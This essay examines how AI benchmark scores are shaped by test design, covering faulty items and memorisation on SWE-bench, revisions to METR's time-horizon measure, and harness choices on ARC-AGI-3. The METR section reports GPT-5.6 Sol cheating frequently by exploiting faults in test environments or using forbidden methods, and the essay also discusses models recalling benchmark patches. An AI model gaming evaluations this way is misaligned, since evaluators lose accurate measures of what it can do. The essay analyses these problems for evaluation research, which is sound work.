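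The four models scored between 6.0 and 14.4 points lower on the disguised repositories. Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change. The models also took more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps went on exploring the repository, so they had apparently been familiar with the original. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study that also suggests familiarity, in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on outside repositories.

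Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on issues posted after the models came out, to check whether the disguise lowered scores simply by making a repository harder to read. It did not lower scores on these issues, which is good evidence that the fall on Verified was due to lost familiarity. But the models needed more steps when the new issues were disguised, so the disguise does make the work somewhat harder, and part of the fall on Verified may have come from that.

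Comparing an old test with a newer one is a weaker way to detect memorisation. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the tests differ in their items as well as in the model's exposure to them, so a lower score on the new test may only mean that its items are harder. Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the idea that public data makes the test invalid, arguing that scores were close to 0% at first even though the answers were already public. This is a good argument against assuming that a model will reproduce whatever is on the internet, but it is less convincing for 2026, when larger models could demonstrably recite some of the repairs.

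Exposure does the most harm when tests are faulty. A faulty item that every model fails does not affect the ranking, but a model that remembers the name "get_annotation" can pass an item that an equally skilled model without that memory would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned that a setting absent from the issue had been added in a later version of the software.

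### A score above the supposed ceiling

If the 82 items that OpenAI's reviewers called faulty were impossible, the highest attainable score on the 500-item test would be 83.6%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five trials. The model failed only about 30 items, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82, assuming Anthropic's copies still had the same faults.

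Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the patches. To check, Anthropic used another model to estimate how likely this was for each one. Removing the suspicious items, which were 8–15% of each SWE-bench test, narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, but admitted that the pattern was consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder items.

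Another possibility is that many of the items were unfair but not impossible. A model that studies how a project names its functions may guess the name that the tests expect. Nobody has published an item-by-item comparison that would separate such guesses from memorized answers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had assumed that the highest achievable score was well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible. Unless the highest achievable score is known, nobody can tell whether a model at 85% is near the maximum or 15 points below it.

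### The recommended replacement

When OpenAI gave up Verified, it recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* (Sawers, 2026) describes Pro as 1,865 tasks divided into public, held-out and commercial sets. OpenAI had found some signs of exposure in Pro too, but they were rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete repair.

The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time it began with all the tasks instead of only those that models failed. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and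 found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

This estimate has a better basis than applying the 59.4% figure to all of Verified would have had, because all 731 tasks in its denominator went through the filter. Here too, "broken" cannot mean "impossible". The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. If all the other broken tasks, 24.7% of the set, had been impossible, no model could have scored above 75.3%.

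Some of the faults were the same as in Verified, such as tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. Both benchmarks use tasks that programmers wrote for one another, often after long discussions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. This would cost more, and the tasks would no longer be samples of real work, which was much of SWE-bench's original appeal.

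### What the published scores still support

Very large score differences probably still reflect some real progress. GPT-4o scored 33.2% in 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in 2026, a gap of 60.7 points. Subtracting the largest scaffold difference in the table above (24.6 points) and the largest drop on disguised tasks (14.4 points) still leaves more than 21 points. Both corrections come from other models, so the remainder does not estimate true progress, but the whole gap would be hard to explain without some.

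A reader can learn almost nothing from small differences in score. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that collects published results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.5 at 80.2%, and GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. With 500 items, the standard error of a single run at 80% is about 1.8 points, not counting differences in scaffold. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* poked fun at the tiny changes between releases, including a drop of 0.1 points, or half an item, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6.

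The faulty items mattered less when models were weaker. GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 items in 2024, and the 82 faulty ones made up at most a quarter of those failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95, and the same 82 could make up 86% of them. So the same test could distinguish models well in 2024 and badly in 2026. For models between these two levels, the most useful scores come from one organisation using one version of its procedure, such as the Bash Only leaderboard or Epoch AI's results from version 2.0.0 onwards.

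### Who can declare the test finished?

OpenAI was well placed to judge Verified because it had paid for the reviews and helped choose the items. Latent Space's interview about the decision was with two OpenAI staff members, including Mia Glaese, who had helped create the test. But OpenAI also competes on Verified. This gave little reason for suspicion in February, when GPT-5.2 was less than a point behind the best published score. There was more reason with Pro, which OpenAI disowned three months after Anthropic's table of April 2026 showed Mythos Preview leading GPT-5.4 by 77.8% to 57.7%. Outsiders can inspect Pro's public tasks, so the case for dropping it does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

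No body has authority over SWE-bench comparable to that of the committees that revised the ohm, so each organisation decides for itself how to treat it. Epoch AI has labelled Verified "Flawed" since at least May 2026, but its page gives no reason for the label, repeats the old error estimate of 5–10%, and was still presenting results in November. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs Pro in a single framework. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS first reproduced OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 to check that its set-up worked.

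Many developers kept reporting Verified after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic did so in April, and Steel.dev also lists 2026 scores from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. A single company can still end the comparison with its own models. Anthropic's April table, for example, has a dash where GPT-5.4's Verified score would be.

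## METR's time horizon: revising a scale while models are being measured on it

METR, the non-profit that asked software maintainers to review SWE-bench patches, reports its best-known results in hours instead of percentages. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR has revised the tasks, software and statistics used to calculate this number while developers kept releasing models for it to measure. In June 2026, it got results of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

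### From success rates to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longest is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit a curve to the results:

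p = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, and *t* is the time a person takes to complete it. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. METR fits *h* and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable.

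A hypothetical model makes nine attempts at each of four task lengths. It succeeds 8 times at 15 minutes, 6 times at 1 hour, 3 times at 4 hours and once at 16 hours. A curve with *h* = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. At 15 minutes, for example, *t* is an eighth of *h*, so p = 1/(1 + 1/8) = 8/9. The curve's 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes.

Now suppose that in three of the eight failed attempts at 16 hours, the model did produce the required result, but reviewers marked the attempts as failures because it had cheated. They could also have left those attempts out or accepted them:

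| Treatment of the three attempts | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 h | 30 min |
| Left out | 2 h 9 min | 28 min |
| Successes | 4 h 8 min | 19 min |

Accepting them doubles the 50% horizon but lowers the 80% horizon, even though the model now has more successes. This happens because one curve has to fit tasks of all lengths. Better results on the longest tasks make the curve flatter (β falls to 0.54), and a flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

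The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may reliably complete some tasks of a given length and reliably fail others. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always completed about a third of them, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The agreements inside the number

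The human times come mostly from people METR pays to attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours instead of 2.5. These people are skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. Dividing every human time by five would divide every horizon by five and leave the shape of the curve unchanged.

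Only successful attempts count towards the mean. On the two sets of longer tasks, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286, so nearly half of the attempts have no effect on the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

METR had no human completion times for 21 of the original tasks, so its researchers estimated them. METR (2026) later checked such estimates on tasks that humans had also completed successfully. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, as far as METR could determine it. Single human attempts were not much more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three.

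Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR also chose the 50% success threshold. In the original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

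METR also picks a scaffold to suit each model after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes current values. Two models on the same chart may therefore have used different tools. This makes sense if the measurand is what a model can do after elicitation, but a difference between two horizons then partly reflects how well METR's staff elicited each model. Staff also limit the tokens and time for each run, check afterwards whether those limits were high enough, and review runs that look like cheating.

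The chart shows few of these choices. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers and businesspeople circulate screenshots of the chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work independently. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

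### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the original procedure, now called Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the wording or the human time of 53 others, bringing the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

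METR then measured 14 models again. These are some of the 50% horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs from its data and refitting the curve. Nearly all the new values lie within the old intervals, but this is only weakly reassuring because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the tasks were in both versions.

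To separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software, METR ran three models in all four combinations:

| Model (minutes) | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Moving to Inspect made little difference on the new tasks. On the old ones, it lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. Part of this is chance, but when METR compared success rates task by task, it found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. It suspects that Vivaria's scaffold suited those two models slightly better, which would be an interaction between model and protocol.

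This is close to how the electrical laboratories handled the change of 1948. METR measured the same models both ways, published both sets of values with the data, and still lets readers switch between them on its chart. However, a laboratory could always measure an old coil again, and old AI models are harder to remeasure. Of the 19 models that METR did not measure again, some were no longer available, and the oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed a substantially different scaffold. METR ran two models on the new tasks under Vivaria, the old software, shortly before their developers withdrew them, and their values in the new series come from those runs.

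METR acknowledges that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that this has slightly changed what it estimates. It says it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks. Without one, nobody can predict how the next batch will move the scale.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR also fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the models' release dates, and the slope gives the time the horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, for models released from 2019 to early 2025. With the models added later in 2025 it was 196 days. The answer depends heavily on where the data start:

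| Models released | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1 | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

If Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes grew for a year, it would reach about 19 hours at the rate in the first row and about 93 hours at the rate in the last. If progress has accelerated, the later windows may better reflect the current rate, but they contain fewer models, and METR gives no margin of error for the since-2024 figures. The identical figures in the first row don't independently confirm each other, because METR reused the old values for models from before 2023.

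The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by lowering the horizon estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones. Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 under Time Horizon 1, and 89 times under Time Horizon 1.1. The revision added about 1.4 doublings over the same two years, although neither model had changed.

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons but has little effect on the slope. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But those variations reinterpret the human times, and changing the tasks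 cut the doubling time for the period since 2023 by 21%. The trend itself could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler notes that the available data cannot rule this out.

Equal doublings may not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each task is for AI from the models' own results and compared this with human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's first value for GPT-4 under 1.1 is 3.5 minutes, and its value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 60 minutes. The models of those years therefore crossed most of this range, and some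 of their doublings may have required little gain in ability.

People who repeat the doubling time often leave out the period it covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, but the 2025 paper gave it as seven. Four months is close to the revised version's figure for the period since 2023.

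### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised large values of β, a technique called regularisation, which made all the curves slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty had therefore inflated the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

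Claude Opus 4.6 was then at the top of the chart. Aigazine, a news site, had reported METR's first value for it as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The correction lowered that value by 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes. Cutting Opus 4.5's value by the full 20% would have lowered it from 320 minutes to 256, less than its value under Time Horizon 1. METR's page lists the correction with its date, so a careful reader can tell which values came before it, but news reports like Aigazine's still give the old ones.

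The mistake prompted METR to test other choices in the analysis. These are some of the results for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| The same slope β for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |

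The second row means that getting better at easy tasks could shorten a model's horizon by three hours. As in the invented example, fewer failures on short tasks make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner. But the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The method in the third row, which gives all models the same slope, did best.

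The adjustment in the fourth row deals with a problem like the one that spoiled the matching of ImageNet pictures. Part of the length METR assigns to its longest tasks is probably error, so models that complete them get too much credit. METR estimates the size of the effect by adding more noise, measuring how much the horizon rises, and extrapolating back to no noise. METR is very unsure of the result and cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

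Almost the entire difference in the last row came from a few public research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. METR suspects that this just shows how much a few tasks can change the result. The difference could also arise if the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

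All of these values lie within Opus 4.6's interval, and METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But nearly all the reasonable alternative analyses it tried lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so the published value seems to be in the upper part of a plausible range rather than the middle.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It usually counts such attempts as failures.

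| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Counted as success | over 270 h | not given |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 24, or more than four and a half doublings, which is about 20 months of progress at the rate since 2023. Leaving the attempts out gives such a wide interval because it removes all the data on several long tasks, and those tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. The interval's upper limit, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

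METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement of what the model can do. Each depends on an assumption that the runs can't be used to test. An attempt in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly. Counting the attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved. Leaving it out is valid only if the remaining attempts are typical, and they are not if models cheat more on hard tasks. Counting it as a success measures a different quantity, the ability to get the result by any means.

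METR applies its usual rule to other models too, so the 11.3 hours can go on the same chart as Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The comparison still isn't fair, because the rule penalises cheating and so its effect grows with how often a model cheats. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks also influence how often it does so. A clearer instruction might have changed the measured horizon without any change in the model's ability.

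METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This is reasonable for a safety assessment, but a model that METR has placed near the trend partly because of the trend cannot also serve as evidence for it. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

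### Too few long tasks

The scarcity of long tasks is the most common criticism of the measure, and METR largely accepts it. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a post by someone who had written some of the tasks, an author of the original paper said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. The author added that a horizon is easy to interpret but uses data inefficiently.

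Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from 6 to 5, or from 43% to 16% of these long tasks. The times for the rest are estimates, and no task in the suite is longer than about 30 hours. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive, and many attempts fail, so the scale depends more on estimates as models improve.

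METR (2026) had already described the new suite as nearly saturated in a February progress report. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and, on the same day, warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This problem affects any model that passes nearly all the tasks, because its results leave the right-hand side of its curve unconstrained, and its horizon then depends on the curve's assumed shape.

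In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America quotes no single horizon for such work, and it is hard to see what one would mean, because if no model completes a task at any length, there is no length at which success falls to 50%.

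### The same hours on other tasks

Other organisations now publish success rates by length of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses this kind of data to argue that METR's chart and forecasts that extend it greatly overstate what AI can do in real work and how fast it is improving.

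METR's curve allows a rough conversion of OpenAI's success rates into time horizons. If all the tasks in each group are assigned the length halfway between the group's limits on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the two success rates give a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. METR's value for Opus 4.6, a model released in February, was 12 hours. The unit is the same, but OpenAI's tasks are messier than METR's, the human times are estimates, and a task that suits one company's researchers may differ in many other ways, so neither organization's figures can be used to correct the other's.

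Naam has a stronger case about the level of the time horizon than about how fast it grows. From March to October the converted 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's since-2023 figure. At 80% success, Naam finds much slower growth than the forecasts predict, and the same two curves do show almost none, from about 13 minutes to 16. Both values are far below the shortest tasks in the calculation, so they are fragile. The choice of success threshold may determine whether OpenAI's tasks show a growth trend at all, though it hardly affected the trend on METR's original tasks, where the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 207 and 204 days respectively.

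## ARC-AGI-3: two official ways of running the same test

METR chooses a scaffold to suit each model it measures. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, instead wanted to give every model the same bare interface on its test, ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, six months after launching the test, the foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on it in two ways and made both official. These runs produced the two scores at the start of this account, 62.7% and 99.9%.

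### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by trial what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" ones and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

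In its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation treats intelligence as efficiency in learning something new. It therefore counts a player's actions, meaning the moves that affect the game, and ignores how long the player thinks between them. For each completed level,

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, ARC Prize gives a model 100% for taking 10, 25% for taking 20 and 1% for taking 100. Unfinished levels score zero. The game's score is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

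Suppose a model completes the first three levels of a six-level game, taking 1, 1.5 and 2 times as many actions as the baseline. Its level scores are 100%, 44% and 25%, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.44 + 3 × 0.25) / 21, or 12.6%.

To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public about $130 for a 90-minute session at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. It excluded its data from online players because it could not be sure they were playing for the first time. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

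ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person solved each game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or 42%, ended with the game solved. In one game, only 2 of 14 people succeeded. The human 100% is not on the same scale as a model's 1%, which is an efficiency score.

### The rescoring of April 2026

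At launch, the baseline for each level was the action count of the second-best human player. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize replaced it with the median action count among people who completed the level. One reason was that luck could affect the best results. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach. ARC Prize also raised a model's maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game.

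Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions, and a model takes 60. The model scores (24/60)², or 16%, under the old rule and (30/60)², or 25%, under the new one.

ARC Prize estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to scores. That would hardly matter for a score in the middle of the scale, but at launch no model had scored even that much. In the paper's first version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. In the revised version, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%.

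A new baseline can reorder models because they complete different levels, and the gap between the second-best player and the median varies by level. Because the formula squares the baseline, it would have had to rise by about 41% on the levels Opus completed to double Opus's score on its own. But some of the games changed too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on the same day. Unlike METR's account of Time Horizon 1.1, the changelog does not separate the effect of the new baseline from that of the new game versions.

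The launch ranking meant very little. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, completing one introductory level as efficiently as the baseline would add 1/21 of a game, or about 0.09 percentage points, to the total score. Gemini's 0.37% would equal about four of these levels, and Opus's 0.50% about six.

### What the official harness let a model remember

ARC Prize announced in March that its official leaderboard would not use a harness, called a scaffold in earlier sections. Some program still has to send the grid to the model and read its move, so in practice ARC Prize used a minimal harness. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt stated that the model's whole reply would be carried over to the next turn.

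The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence and exclude that of engineers who had studied the games. It had evidence that the engineers' knowledge could raise a model's score. A team at Duke University had built a harness around a few public games. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the minimal harness was distorting the results. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the leaderboard, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to two features of the harness. Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes,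 but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, a grid takes 4,096, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, while some games last hundreds of moves.

OpenAI ran Sol again on the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning in the conversation. The other, *compaction*, replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI concluded that benchmarks measure choices about settings, harness and prompts along with the model.

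The experiment is good evidence that the harness was lowering Sol's score. It doesn't show which setting helped more, because OpenAI published no score for either one alone. It also doesn't show whether the harness lowered Sol's score more than its competitors' scores, since OpenAI tested only its own model.

According to the blog Noqta, ARC Prize answered that it needed one method for all developers. But Chollet would allow general settings open to every customer, though not harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". This left open the possibility of a second official harness.

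### Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported on both harnesses. The *Standard* harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the developer's own memory-management features, which for Astra are the same two OpenAI had tried with Sol. ARC Prize ran the model on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before replying.

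| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 points |
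| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 points |

Raising reasoning effort from low to max adds 45.2 points under Standard and 0.6 under the adapter. OpenAI's account of Sol suggests that a model needs more reasoning on each move when its earlier reasoning is discarded, because it has to work out the game again instead of reusing what it has already worked out. However, the model already scores 96.7% under the adapter with no reasoning effort, which leaves at most 3.3 points to gain, so effort might matter more there on harder games.

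The bottom of the Standard column is odd because Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize ran each combination only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the 17.7-point gap. Even if every game had scored either 0% or 100%, which gives the most variation possible, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs would be about 8 points. ARC Prize offers no explanation. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may have done more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may have done that reasoning in private, which the harness discards.

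The adapter cost 34% to 60% less at every level of effort. Under the adapter, cost also fell as effort and score rose, presumably because a model that plays better needs fewer moves and so makes fewer requests.

All twelve runs cost more than $10,000, which was still ARC Prize's limit for a semi-private run in its November 2026 testing policy. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000. Applied literally, the note would exclude every Astra result, including the two that made headlines.

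### Was it the same harness in July and September?

Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% are comparable only if the official harness ARC Prize used in July was the same as its Standard harness in September. The descriptions match. In March, the model's visible reply carried over to the next turn. In July, OpenAI found that the model kept its notes but lost its private reasoning, and in September ARC Prize described Standard in much the same terms. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize also calls the provider adapter "new", which implies that Standard was not new.

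It is less certain that the details match. In its September account, ARC Prize does not mention the limit of 175,000 characters or state that the software was unchanged, and its *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* still labelled the software a beta version that month. The limit could matter, given what OpenAI found about memory. But keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score by a combined total of only 25 points on the public games, and Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points. Even a large unannounced change would probably leave more than half of that lead. Running Sol again on the September version would settle the question.

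### A shared interface or the developer's own

ARC Prize defends Standard on the grounds that a shared interface lets people compare models from different developers, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions because it can write down whatever it needs to remember. Astra did this to some extent. It invented a compact shorthand for coordinates, the lengths of moving parts and planned moves, and carried it from turn to turn.

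A neutral interface may still favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately in a conversation that keeps the reasoning. Discarding that reasoning may lower their scores more than it lowers those of a model trained to put its plans in its replies, which would be an interaction between model and protocol.

OpenAI's models are probably not the only ones at a disadvantage under Standard. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.16%, completed every level of the 25 public games with the company's software for building agents. But the software also let Opus search a log of the game and run code, and Opus wrote 734 scripts, so it had more help than better memory alone. The claim also comes from a vendor, and ARC Prize had warned in March that a harness whose designers know the public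 games can reach 100% on them. Finding out which models Standard favours would require running models from several developers on the same games under both harnesses and comparing their gains. ARC Prize's table allows this comparison only for Astra.

Standard is not quite neutral between models and people either. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no notepad or code interpreter. But they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. Under Standard, a model can do this only if it writes the thought down, so its score partly reflects skill at taking notes. ARC Prize may reasonably want to measure that skill, but the human baseline does not test it.

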